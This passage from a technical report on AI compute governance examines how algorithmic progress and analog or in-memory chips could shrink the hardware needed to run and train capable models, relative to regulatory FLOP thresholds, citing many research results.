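The brain is much weaker evidence about how far digital chips can improve. Neurons are slow, work in parallel in enormous numbers, and keep memory and processing in the same place, so the brain is not the kind of machine whose limit Ho and colleagues estimated. There is also no agreed way to convert what the brain does into FLOP, so its 20 watts can't be turned into an efficiency ratio. A digital chip at their central limit could perform about 9 × 10^16 four-bit operations per second on 20 watts, as many as ten B200s perform. Whether that would be enough to do what a brain does is unknown, and depends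 on algorithms as well as hardware.

The comparison with training is even looser. A brain running at 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, while the 10^26 FLOP run uses about 96 million. But a child starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and learns from far less text than a language model. Some of the difference is probably due to the brain's better learning methods, which a developer could in principle use on existing chips.

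### Gains from software

Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in the cost of AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and finds that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

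Hardware performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, which accounts for a factor of 1.5 out of the 13. Smaller models that perform as well as larger ones, and better code for running them, explain part of the remaining almost ninefold yearly gain. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports a 2.7-fold speed-up from software changes on the same Nvidia hardware.

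However, the 13-fold figure describes prices, which also reflect competition. Prices fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove such effects by looking only at open models and dividing out the falling price of hardware. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post that compares several estimates.

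These figures are also for running models. A model that takes little compute to run may have taken a lot to create, because developers often train small models on the outputs of much larger ones. For training, the same post quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Another post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues that the rate is far higher for developers who only want to match what others have already achieved. A commenter on that post thought its estimate was too high but that threefold a year was too low.

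Even with the eight-month figure, if chips also become 40 per cent more efficient each year, a developer could train an equally good model on one megawatt after about 2.7 years instead of 11. Software would contribute a factor of 16 to the 40-fold saving, and chips a factor of 2.5. The run would take only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold as well as the American one.

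## In-memory and analog chips for running models

The physical limit that Ho and colleagues estimated applies only to digital chips that keep memory and arithmetic separate. In-memory chips combine the two. Some also multiply with analog circuits, which represent numbers as physical quantities, such as currents, instead of binary digits. Most of these designs are for inference. If they worked at scale, a machine that runs a capable model could shrink much faster than trends in ordinary chips suggest.

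### The cost of fetching a weight

According to Ho and colleagues, reading one 16-bit weight from external memory takes about 80 picojoules, while the multiplication and addition that use it take 0.3 picojoules. Reading takes more energy largely because the bits must travel from a separate memory chip, and longer wires take more energy to charge than the short ones between a multiplier's transistors.

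A busy machine can use each reading of a model's weights for many requests. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, note that the demands of moving weights most clearly exceed those of arithmetic when a chip handles few requests at once. In-memory computing therefore offers the most to someone running a single copy of a model on a private machine.

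### Multiplying with a grid of wires

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying a matrix of weights by a list of inputs. An analog chip does this with a crossbar, a grid of wires with a small memory device at each crossing. The chip sets each device's conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it, in proportion to one weight. It then applies a voltage to each row in proportion to one input. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is its conductance times the voltage, *I* = *GV*. The currents from all the devices in a column add up in a shared wire, so the total current is the sum of these products.

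A layer with inputs 1 and 2 might have weights of 2 and 3 for its first output and 1 and 4 for its second. The first output is then 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8, and the second is 1 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 9. In an analog circuit, 10 microsiemens of conductance could represent a weight of 1, and 0.1 volts could represent an input of 1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 V | 20 µS, giving 2 µA | 10 µS, giving 1 µA |
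| Row 2, at 0.2 V | 30 µS, giving 6 µA | 40 µS, giving 8 µA |
| Total current | 8 µA | 9 µA |

One microampere represents 1, so the two currents give the answer. The weights stay in place, and a larger grid takes no more steps. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes an IBM chip whose arrays each have 256 rows and 256 columns, so one array can do 65,536 multiplications at once.

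IBM's chip uses phase-change memory, made of a material that conducts better as more of it crystallizes. IBM Research says an electrical pulse can set the material anywhere between its least and most conductive states, and it keeps its state when the power is off. Other companies use resistive memory (RRAM or ReRAM), in which a pulse changes the resistance of a thin layer of oxide. Conductance can't be negative, so designers represent a weight by the difference between the conductances of separate devices. IBM uses four devices per weight, two for each sign.

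### Digital in-memory chips

A digital in-memory chip also keeps weights beside the arithmetic, but it stores them as ordinary bits and multiplies them with ordinary logic gates, so it adds no analog noise. IBM's NorthPole is one example. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy et al., 2025) describes a research prototype with 288 NorthPole cards in one rack. The prototype draws 30 kilowatts, about as much as three H100 servers, and has a memory bandwidth of 3.7 petabytes per second, 46 times that of those servers' 24 chips combined. It can run three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model for 28 simultaneous users and give each user a new token every 2.8 milliseconds.

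Its weakness is memory capacity. The whole rack holds only one 70-billion-parameter model, which at 4 bits per weight would fill less than half the memory of a single H100. Such chips store weights in SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, and SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025, *Analog Foundation Models*).

Naveen Verma, chief executive of the analog chip company EnCharge AI, told Semiconductor Engineering that putting digital adders inside the memory brings only incremental gains, because the arithmetic uses as much energy as before. His company sells the analog alternative, but the NorthPole figures are consistent with his claim. The NorthPole rack performs about 3.8 × 10^12 four-bit operations per second per watt, less than half the figure for a B200 chip alone. The comparison somewhat disadvantages NorthPole, which uses an older manufacturing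 process and whose figure covers a complete system. NorthPole's advantage is in bandwidth and response time.

### Where analog errors come from

Analog arithmetic is never exact, and errors enter at every stage. At the input, a digital-to-analog converter turns each number into a voltage or a pulse. An 8-bit converter has 256 levels, so it rounds numbers that fall between two levels and clips those outside its range. Designers usually fix the range in advance because recalculating it for every token would use too much energy.

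The weights are inexact too. To set a device, the chip sends a pulse, reads the conductance, and repeats with corrections until the value is close enough. The remaining error is called programming noise. If the 40-microsiemens device in the example ends up at 37, the second column carries 8.4 microamperes instead of 9, and a converter that produces only whole numbers gives 8. According to Büchel and colleagues, programming noise is the main source of error in IBM's 64-core chip.

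Read noise is a small random fluctuation each time the chip uses a device, while drift is a slow change in the stored value. In phase-change memory, conductance falls over time, and the chip can correct the average fall by multiplying its outputs by a single factor. But devices drift by different amounts, so the operator eventually has to rewrite the weights. Paul Karazuba, a vice president at the chip designer Expedera, told Semiconductor Engineering that worries about ageing tend to scare away potential customers.

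An analog-to-digital converter at the output measures each column's current. Widening the converter's range to avoid clipping large results makes its rounding coarser. The power and area of analog circuits grow exponentially with precision. Vishal Sarin, chief executive of the start-up Sagence, said that without output converters its chip would use three to four orders of magnitude less current per operation than conventional designs, and that precise converters reduce that advantage by one order of magnitude.

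A large model's matrices don't fit in one array, so engineers divide each matrix into tiles. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs 256 arrays the size of IBM's, and sixteen of them contribute to each output. Each array's partial result passes through a separate converter before digital circuits add the results, so the rounding errors accumulate. But each tile can use its own scale for converting weights into conductances, which raised the accuracy of an unmodified model by 1.8 percentage points in simulations by Büchel and colleagues.

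### Why attention stays digital

A crossbar suits weights because they stay the same from one request to the next. But attention, the step in which a language model relates each new token to earlier ones, multiplies numbers the model has just produced. For every token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and stores them in a "KV cache" to use for all later tokens. An analog KV cache would have to program new devices throughout the conversation. Programming non-volatile memory takes about a thousand times as long as rewriting SRAM, and new entries are used before anyone can calibrate them.

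Noise in the cache also makes a model's predictions much worse. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated this noise using errors measured on hundreds of chips. The noise raised Qwen3-14B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9.05 to 19.11. The first few tokens and the most recent ones were the most sensitive. Keeping those in digital memory and the rest in analog memory cut average perplexity across nine models from 33.91 to 11.95, close to the 11.06 measured without noise. A partly analog cache may therefore be possible, but most designs still do attention digitally.

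The digital part limits the overall saving. Suppose it accounts for a tenth of a model's energy use, and analog arrays cut the rest a hundredfold. Total energy use then falls to 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109 of the original, about a ninefold reduction. The digital share grows with the length of the text. Sharad Chole, Expedera's chief scientist, said that weights dominate at 256 tokens, but that at 32,000 the model's intermediate results start to matter more. Automated agents that work through long documents would therefore gain less than a chatbot that answers short questions.

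### Making a model tolerate the errors

Hardware-aware training exposes a model to simulated hardware errors so that it learns to tolerate real ones. Büchel and colleagues applied it to Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Under simulated programming noise from IBM's 64-core chip, the unmodified model's average score on nine benchmarks fell from 70.0 to 62.0 per cent, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 79.9 to 58.5.

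The team then had the original model generate 20 billion tokens of text. They trained a copy to match the original's predictions while adding random errors to its weights and keeping the weights within a narrow range. The copy's average score with noise was 66.2, and it scored 71.4 in mathematics. Limiting the range of the weights helped more than adding the errors. Noise had also reduced the share of harmful prompts that the original model refused from 82 to 73 per cent, and the retrained copy refused 81 per cent.

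This retraining took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. That is far below any legal threshold, but it still occupied 96 older Nvidia chips for more than nine days. A larger model would need proportionally more chip time.

In November 2026, Karfakis and Gupta reported simulations of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, on resistive memory with 6-bit output converters. One day after programming, the model's average accuracy on four benchmarks had fallen from 74.4 to 27.0 per cent. Most of the questions have four possible answers, so 27.0 per cent is barely better than guessing. Their method, which requires no retraining, restored accuracy to 72.2 per cent.

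The method changes how the arrays represent the calculation but not its exact result. Let μ be the average input and *x*′ = *x* − μ. A layer that computes *y* = *Wx* can equally well compute

*y* = *R*ᵀ(*RWS*ᵀ)(*Sx*′) + *W*μ

where *R* and *S* are rotations, which mix the numbers in a list without changing its overall length, and *R*ᵀ and *S*ᵀ reverse them. The array stores the rotated weights, *RWS*ᵀ. The term *W*μ is the same for every input, so the engineers compute it once and add it digitally, which keeps it away from the noisy circuits.

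The rotations reduce outliers. To represent a list such as (8, 0, 0, 0), a converter or memory device must cover a range up to 8, which leaves few levels for small values. A suitable rotation turns the list into (−4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but half the peak. The chip can then use finer steps, and a given error in conductance has less effect. The extra digital work is less than 1 per cent of the model's operations.

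Retraining still works slightly better than Karfakis and Gupta's method. When they reproduced IBM's test on the four benchmarks that both teams used, Phi-3-mini scored 72.9 per cent with noise and no correction, 78.4 with their method, and 79.7 with IBM's retrained weights. Larger models recovered better. For a model with only a billion parameters, the gap was wider, with 42.8 for their method and 45.5 for retraining. With their method, anyone with suitable chips could adapt an open-weight model without a training run.

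In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024) leave the analog weights unchanged and train small digital add-ons, about 1 per cent of the model's size, to compensate for the errors. An owner can also give the model a new task by replacing the add-ons, without rewriting the analog weights.

### Measured and simulated results

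None of these results for models with billions of parameters comes from an analog chip.

| Work | Largest test | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Gallo and colleagues | Small image and text networks | Fabricated 64-core chip | 92.81% on CIFAR-10, an image test |
| Zuo and colleagues | Matrix equations, 16 × 16 | Fabricated resistive memory | 24-bit precision |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Simulated | Add-ons trained despite noise |
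| Büchel and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | Simulated with noise from the 64-core chip | 62.0% raised to 66.2% |
| Karfakis and Gupta | Phi-4, 14 billion | Simulated | 27.0% raised to 72.2% |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, KV cache | Simulated with noise from hundreds of chips | Perplexity doubled without protection |

According to Büchel and colleagues, earlier tests of hardware-aware training on real chips used networks with fewer than 50 million parameters. Karfakis and Gupta cite a 2025 demonstration of ALBERT on a 14-nanometre analog chip. ALBERT is a small language model, but it is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

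The simulations are somewhat credible because several of them use errors measured on real devices, but they model individual arrays much better than they model a machine built from thousands of chips. Faulty cells are one problem at that scale. On 63 of the 64 cores in IBM's chip, more than 99 per cent of the cells could reach both extremes of conductance, but even one faulty cell in a thousand would give a 14-billion-parameter model 14 million faulty weights. Nobody has yet tested a model of that size on real arrays.

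### What the headline gains compare

IBM's analog chip reaches a peak of 9.76 × 10^12 eight-bit operations per second per watt, 3.5 times the H100's roughly 2.8 × 10^12, despite an older manufacturing process. That peak applies to a fast mode that multiplies in a single pass. Le Gallo and colleagues ran all their accuracy experiments in a more precise mode that takes four passes, which probably lowers the chip's efficiency to about the H100's level.

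The comparison is very different when a conventional chip serves one user, because it then uses 80 picojoules to fetch each weight for just two operations, or 40 picojoules per operation. IBM's chip uses 0.1 picojoules per operation in its fast mode and perhaps 0.4 in its precise one, so the conventional chip uses 100 to 400 times as much energy. Both calculations leave out attention and the links between chips. An analog chip could therefore look hundreds of times more efficient than a GPU serving one user, but no more efficient than a busy one.

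Karfakis and Gupta quote a projection that analog systems could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as an A100. The projection comes from a 2023 study of an accelerator that IBM had designed but not built, and it holds only for models whose weights all fit on the arrays. The advantage would shrink to between 13 and 47 times against the newer B200, which does roughly three times as much work per watt as the A100.

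Büchel and colleagues cite a still higher figure, up to a thousandfold, for arrays stacked in three dimensions. Their figure is for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Such models suit the technology because idle weights in non-volatile memory need no power. However, Verma objects that storing every weight permanently wastes silicon, since many cells sit idle while a few do most of the computation.

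### Peking University's thousandfold claim

The best-known recent claim for analog computing concerns solving matrix equations, which ordinary inference doesn't require. *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that analog computing could offer 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of leading digital processors. Running a language model means computing *Ax* when *A* and *x* are known. The Peking University team's circuits start with *A* and a result *b*, and find the *x* for which *Ax* = *b*. Solving such equations is useful in wireless communication, scientific computing and some methods of training.

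In the experiment, one circuit gives an answer accurate to only a few bits. A second set of arrays multiplies that answer by *A* at high precision to find the remaining error, which goes back into the first circuit. Each cycle adds about three bits, and after ten cycles the team had inverted a 16-by-16 matrix to 24-bit precision. Precision near that level had long been difficult to achieve with analog hardware.

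The thousandfold throughput and hundredfold energy efficiency figures are projections that assume much larger single arrays and circuits that respond about six times faster. Using the response times they measured, the team estimates about ten times the throughput of digital processors and three to five times the energy efficiency, on 128 by 128 matrices. The throughput comparison is also with one core of an H100, which has about 17,000 cores, so a thousandfold gain over one core is only about 6 per cent of the whole chip's throughput. The hundredfold figure is more meaningful because the energy comparison doesn't have this problem.

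A Chinese company, Anatrix, has since turned the research into a product design. *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip*, an article in the state-owned newspaper Global Times, reported in November 2026 that the company's AX100 had solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds. The reported tests covered updating a model's parameters, controlling robots and processing wireless signals, and none involved running a language model.

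### How many chips a model would need

IBM's 64-core chip stores 64 × 256 × 256 = 4,194,304 weights on a square of silicon 12 millimetres wide. Holding the 14 billion weights of a model like Phi-4 would take

14,000,000,000 / 4,194,304 ≈ 3,338 chips.

Together, the IBM chips would take up almost half a square metre of silicon. One H100 can store the same weights at 16 bits each. Slightly fewer IBM chips would actually be needed, because Karfakis and Gupta keep the model's first and last layers digital.

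Newer designs hold more weights. In October 2026, the Silicon Valley company TetraMem announced that it had completed the design of the MLX300, a 12-nanometre chip with room for 64 million 4-bit weights (Estado de Minas, *TetraMem avança na computação analógica in-memory*, 2026). The company aims for more than 50 × 10^12 operations per second per watt, but the chip is still being manufactured. The table compares capacities, with NorthPole's based on the 70-billion-parameter model that fills its rack.

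| Chip | Weights per chip | Chips for 14 billion weights | Chips for Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 64-core, analog | 4.2 million | 3,338 | 96,560 |
| TetraMem MLX300, analog | 64 million | 219 | 6,329 |
| IBM NorthPole, digital | 243 million | 58 | 1,667 |
| Nvidia H100, 16-bit weights | 40 billion | 1 | 11 |

Two hundred small chips could fit in a cabinet, so a 14-billion-parameter analog machine is conceivable with designs close to production. The 405-billion-parameter model, however, would need thousands of chips to exchange intermediate results for every token, and the energy for that traffic would reduce the energy savings. Three-dimensional stacking is the most likely remedy, and Büchel and colleagues think it could fit even trillion-parameter models into a small space. Li and colleagues are more cautious about the near term. They consider 25 million parameters practical on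 today's analog chips and expect that future ones may support about 300 million.

### What is on sale

No analog chip for large language models appears to have reached the market by late 2026. According to Semiconductor Engineering, Mythic, the most closely watched of the early companies, failed to bring a chip based on flash memory to market. Sagence and EnCharge later tried different circuits.

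The analog products that customers can order or test are tiny. *POLYN Technology Announces First Silicon-Implemented NASP Chip* (Oliver, 2025) describes a chip that detects whether somebody is speaking and uses about 34 microwatts. POLYN planned to take orders from January 2026. TetraMem's MLX200 is for audio, wearable devices and sensors. Evaluation samples were due to start in the second half of 2026, according to Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (2026). Even the later MLX300 is for sound, vision and small language models.

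Digital designs are further ahead. d-Matrix (2026) announced in June that Corsair, its inference accelerator, was in full production and would soon ship in volume to cloud companies and AI laboratories. Corsair does digital arithmetic inside its memory. Buyers install it in data centres next to GPUs, which process the user's prompt before Corsair generates the reply. The first in-memory chips to matter for large models are therefore going to the facilities that are easiest to monitor.

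### Production on older lines

Some analog chips don't need an advanced factory. The Peking University team used a commercial 40-nanometre line, POLYN's design method works on lines from 40 to 90 nanometres, and Anatrix says mature processes are enough for the AX100. These lines don't need the newest lithography machines, and many more companies run them than run advanced lines. The Peking University and POLYN chips would fall outside the 28-nanometre definition in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

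The chips with more capacity mostly come from finer processes. IBM made its chip at 14 nanometres in its own research facility, and TSMC makes TetraMem's MLX200 on its 22-nanometre line. Corsair also depends on TSMC. EnCharge's analog design stores bits in SRAM and adds them up with capacitors. Verma says the design benefits from the most advanced processes because they control the spacing of wires more precisely.

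Chips made on an older production line therefore store less. The larger of the Peking University chips has about a million cells of 3 bits each. At one cell per weight, a 14-billion-parameter model would fill more than 13,000 such chips, or twice as many if each weight needed a pair of cells to allow for negative values. A manufacturer could certainly make denser chips than this research device, but it would have to increase the density greatly and add the memory material to its process. TetraMem says resistive memory complicates manufacturing very little, though its evidence comes from TSMC.

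A complete machine would also need conventional digital processors for attention and ordinary memory for the KV cache. The processors could be weaker than an H100, since the arrays would do most of the multiplication. A project avoiding controlled chips entirely would have to find uncontrolled processors and memory too, and would need more of both to handle longer texts.

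## In-memory and analog chips for training models

The analog machines described so far would only run models already trained on ordinary chips. Training on analog hardware is much harder, because the chip has to change its weights accurately as well as multiply by them. If analog training worked at scale, it would matter more to compute monitoring than analog inference does, because the legal thresholds apply to training compute.

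### What training adds to inference

Running a model takes one matrix multiplication per layer for each token. Training takes three of about the same size, which gives the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. The forward pass computes a layer's outputs, *y* = *Wx*, as in inference. The backward pass uses the errors in those outputs, δ, to compute *W*ᵀδ, which shows how the previous layer's outputs should change. The third multiplication combines every input with every error to give the gradient, which measures how the total error depends on each weight. Each weight then changes by −α × input × error, where α is the learning rate, a small number.

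In the earlier crossbar example, inputs of 1 and 2 produced outputs of 8 and 9. Suppose the correct outputs were 7 and 11, so the errors are 1 and −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change as follows.

| | Output 1, error 1 | Output 2, error −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 |
| Input 2 | 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 | 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 |

The same inputs now give 7.5 and 10, which halves both errors. A crossbar can do the backward pass with the same devices by applying the errors to the columns and reading the currents from the rows.

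During training, the chip must also store each layer's inputs until the errors propagate back to that layer, so an analog machine still needs a lot of ordinary memory. It must update its weights thousands or millions of times, usually by tiny amounts.

### Changing the weights in place

*Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices* (Gokmen and Vlasov, 2016) proposed having the array update its own weights, an idea Tayfun Gokmen's group at IBM has worked on ever since. The chip sends random trains of short pulses along every row and column, with more pulses for larger inputs and errors. Each pulse has half the voltage needed to change a device, so a device changes only when a row pulse and a column pulse coincide (*Update Disturbance‐Resilient Analog ReRAM Crossbar Arrays for In‐Memory Deep Learning Accelerators*). If a row carries a pulse in 20 per cent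 of time slots and a column in 50 per cent, they coincide in about 10 per cent. This multiplies the input by the error, as the weight update requires.

Every device in the array changes at once, so a larger array takes no longer to update. A digital processor would have to calculate 262,144 separate changes for an array of 512 by 512 weights.

### Steps of unequal size

The method assumes that upward and downward pulses change a device's conductance by the same amount, but in most materials they don't. As conductance approaches the top of its range, upward steps shrink and downward steps grow, and near the bottom the reverse happens. The two are equal at a point in between, called the symmetry point.

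Suppose a weight *w* can range from −1 to 1 with its symmetry point at 0. In a simple model of such a device, an intended rise of Δ produces a rise of Δ(1 − *w*), and an intended fall of Δ produces a fall of Δ(1 + *w*). Suppose also that the weight starts at its correct value of 0.5, and that the intended updates from the training examples alternate between a rise and a fall of 0.1. A digital weight would stay around 0.5. The analog weight rises by 0.05 to 0.55, then falls by 0.155 to 0.395. After a second pair of updates it is at 0.31, and after ten pairs it is at about 0.01.

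In real training, the gradient pushes the weight back towards 0.5, and the weight settles where that push balances the drift. Say the average intended change is α(0.5 − *w*), and random differences between examples add or subtract 0.25α. The drift is then 0.25α*w* on average, and the two balance when

0.5 − *w* = 0.25*w*, or *w* = 0.4.

The learning rate has cancelled out, so smaller steps bring the weight no closer to 0.5. Tianyi Chen's group, then at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and now at Cornell, found that this happens in general. *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing* (Wu, Rasch and colleagues, 2024) proved that ordinary gradient training on such devices leaves a lasting error, which depends on the noise in the data and the asymmetry of the devices. When the researchers repeatedly halved the learning rate in a simulation, the error shrank with digital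 weights but not with analog ones.

### The Tiki-Taka algorithms

Gokmen's group found a way to make the drift harmless. In *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, Gokmen and Haensch (2020) introduced Tiki-Taka, an algorithm that collects gradients on an auxiliary array and transfers them to the main weights at intervals. Once the main weights are right, the increases and decreases from the training examples balance out, and the drift pulls the auxiliary array to its symmetry point. The chip treats that point as zero and leaves the main weights unchanged. In *Neural Network Training With Asymmetric Crosspoint Elements*, Onen, Gokmen and colleagues (2022) argue that asymmetry can even be useful.

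Wu, Rasch and colleagues proved that Tiki-Taka removes the lasting error on devices like the one in the example, whose steps change linearly with the weight. Training is then "exact" in the sense that it reaches a point where the average gradient is zero, though this may not be the best possible set of weights. Ordinary digital training has the same guarantee.

Every device has its own symmetry point, which complicates the method. *Enabling Training of Neural Networks on Noisy Hardware* (Gokmen, 2021) describes a second version that filters out noise with a digital buffer but needs another array to store these points. *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* (Rasch, Carta and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy fell significantly when the stored points were off by 5 per cent of the device's range. Engineers can rarely program resistive memory more precisely than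 that.

The same paper offers two remedies. The first flips the sign of the incoming gradients at intervals and flips it back on reading, so that a constant error in the stored zero point cancels out. It tolerates errors of up to about 25 per cent. The second, called AGAD, also calculates the zero point digitally from recent readings, so it doesn't need a stored one. In simulations, both came close to the accuracy of digital training on three networks with at most 235,000 weights.

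AGAD first ran on real resistive memory in 2026, on a much smaller scale. Lee, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array*, used two-by-two arrays of devices with about nine distinguishable levels each. The task was to learn a target value of −0.5 for weights on one diagonal. The mean squared error fell to 0.005, a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. The experiment is good evidence that the update works on imperfect devices, but it provides little evidence about networks with millions of weights.

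### Too few levels, and updates that are too small

*In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training usually needs at least 8 bits of precision per weight, or 256 levels. Resistive memory typically offers about 4 bits, or 16 levels. In the paper's simulation, the original Tiki-Taka algorithm failed to train even a small digit-reading network on devices with 20 levels or fewer. Electrochemical memory, which changes conductance by moving ions, can have thousands of levels but is difficult to manufacture alongside ordinary circuits.

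Their solution is to spread each weight over several arrays, each correcting the error left by the one before. Suppose the devices can store only multiples of 0.1 and the weight should be 0.537. One array holds 0.5, another holds 0.3 but counts for a tenth as much, and a third holds 0.7 and counts for a hundredth. The sum is 0.5 + 0.03 + 0.007 = 0.537. The learning algorithm has to find these values while the earlier arrays are still changing, so it trains the later ones more slowly. The extra arrays require more silicon. Tiki-Taka already doubles the number of arrays, so a 14-billion-parameter model would need nearly 6,700 chips with the capacity of IBM's 64-core one, and each additional correcting array per weight would add thousands more.

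Updates are also lost when they are smaller than one step. If a device moves in steps of 0.01 and each update is 0.003, rounding down discards every update and the weight never changes. Random pulses avoid this by making a full step about three times in ten, which is right on average but adds noise. A digital accumulator is more exact because it stores the running total. After four updates the total is 0.012, so it sends one pulse and carries over the remaining 0.002.

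### Wear

IBM Research's *New algorithms open possibilities for training AI models on analog chips* says that changing the devices' physical state trillions of times would also degrade their structure and make them less accurate. For this reason, developers usually train on digital hardware and then copy the finished weights to an analog chip.

Rasch and colleagues counted the pulses in simulated training of a small image network. The busiest device in the gradient array received 0.5 to 4 pulses per training example, about 10,000 times as many as the busiest main weight. If the same rate applied to each token in a training run as long as Llama 3 405B's (15.6 trillion tokens), the busiest gradient devices would receive 8 trillion to 60 trillion pulses, and the busiest main weights a few billion. Language models may behave differently from a small image network, but the gradient array clearly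 needs a far more durable device. With AGAD, this could be a capacitor, which loses its charge quickly but only has to hold a value while the chip processes hundreds of examples.

### Adding up the gradients digitally

Another approach keeps the forward and backward passes on the analog arrays but computes and adds up the gradients in digital circuits. The chip then writes to the arrays only once per batch of examples, which greatly reduces wear. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Analog Training Scale*, argue that larger models need precise digital gradients because most of the contributions to a gradient cancel out. For example, contributions of +10.0 and −9.9 leave only 0.1, and a small rounding error in either can be larger than that. In an all-digital test, they found that rounding weights or activations to 8 bits did almost no harm, but rounding gradients to 8 bits ruined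 the training.

The extra precision slows training. Rasch and colleagues estimated that for an array of 512 by 512 weights, digital accumulation takes about 3,000 nanoseconds per example and AGAD about 62. Gokmen is an author of both papers, and their disagreement reflects a trade-off between precision and speed. IBM Research reports that its in-memory algorithms showed an unexplained loss of accuracy on larger networks, and digital gradients are a plausible remedy.

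Computing the gradients limits how much energy analog arrays can save, because it is a third of the arithmetic in training. If that third takes as much energy as it does on an ordinary chip, the total can fall by at most a factor of three, even if the analog arrays use no energy at all. Analog arrays also save less on memory reads in training than in serving a single user.

### Adapting Llama models

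A developer can avoid most of these problems by starting from a trained model. In October 2026, Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, simulated this with Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The original weights stay fixed on analog arrays. Beside each adapted matrix *W*, the method trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, so that the layer computes

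*y* = *Wx* + 2*BAx*.

The matrix *A* reduces the input to eight numbers, and *B* expands them again. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, *A* and *B* together add 65,536 trainable weights to almost 17 million fixed ones. Earlier work by Li, Ferro and colleagues kept such add-ons on digital processors. This design puts them on analog arrays too and uses a digital accumulator for small updates.

With noisy inputs and 100 levels per device, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 35.4 per cent of 512 factual questions exactly right. Removing the rescaling that protects small inputs from rounding lowered the score to 18.4 per cent, and removing the accumulator instead lowered it to 19.9 per cent. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 18.0 per cent with both techniques and zero without the accumulator. The simulated conditions were favourable in some respects, since only the attention matrices in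 the larger model's first six blocks were analog, and its eight most troublesome input channels used a path with no conversion errors.

This adaptation is far from training a model from scratch, because the fixed weights already contain nearly all of the model's knowledge. Digital chips produced those weights, which need to be written to the analog devices only once. The adaptation took 2,000 steps and at most 4.1 million tokens, or about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in under six minutes at 40 per cent of its top speed. Training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15.6 trillion tokens would take nearly six million times as much compute. Analog hardware therefore gives somebody adapting an open-weight model little advantage over a single ordinary chip.

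### The largest models trained so far

The model in *Making Analog Training Scale* appears to be the largest language model yet trained from scratch in a detailed simulation of analog hardware. It has 123.5 million parameters and was trained on about 2.5 billion tokens in 5,028 updates. The simulated devices were electrochemical cells with about 1,000 levels, and digital circuits handled the gradients.

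An earlier digital-gradient method learned essentially nothing on the smaller models in the same study. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 10.8, which is what random guessing among the 50,257 possible tokens would give. The new method reached 4.87 with a 30-million-parameter model, against 4.55 for digital training, so its perplexity was about 38 per cent higher. As models grew, the loss fell at nearly the same rate for the new method and digital training. This is encouraging, but the trend rests on five small models trained once each.

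The simulation shows that the algorithm works despite the modelled errors, but not whether a real machine would save energy. It included 16-bit input converters and 9-bit output converters but did not count the energy they would use, and it did not model the limited size of real arrays.

Physical experiments are much smaller. In the largest one that Wu, Gokmen and colleagues list, Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues trained an image network with about 205,000 analog weights in 2018. Even a thousand passes through its 50,000 images would take only about 6 × 10^13 FLOP. The list excludes experiments that kept some of the trained layers digital.

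A far larger model partly qualifies for the record, because light performed one step of its training. Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, trained a language model with 1.07 billion parameters using a device that scatters laser light. The device multiplied the final errors by a fixed random matrix, which replaced part of the backward pass, and digital chips did the rest. Training made two passes over 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue and took about 20 hours, compared with two hours by the usual method.

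The table compares these runs with the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, using the usual rules of thumb for compute.

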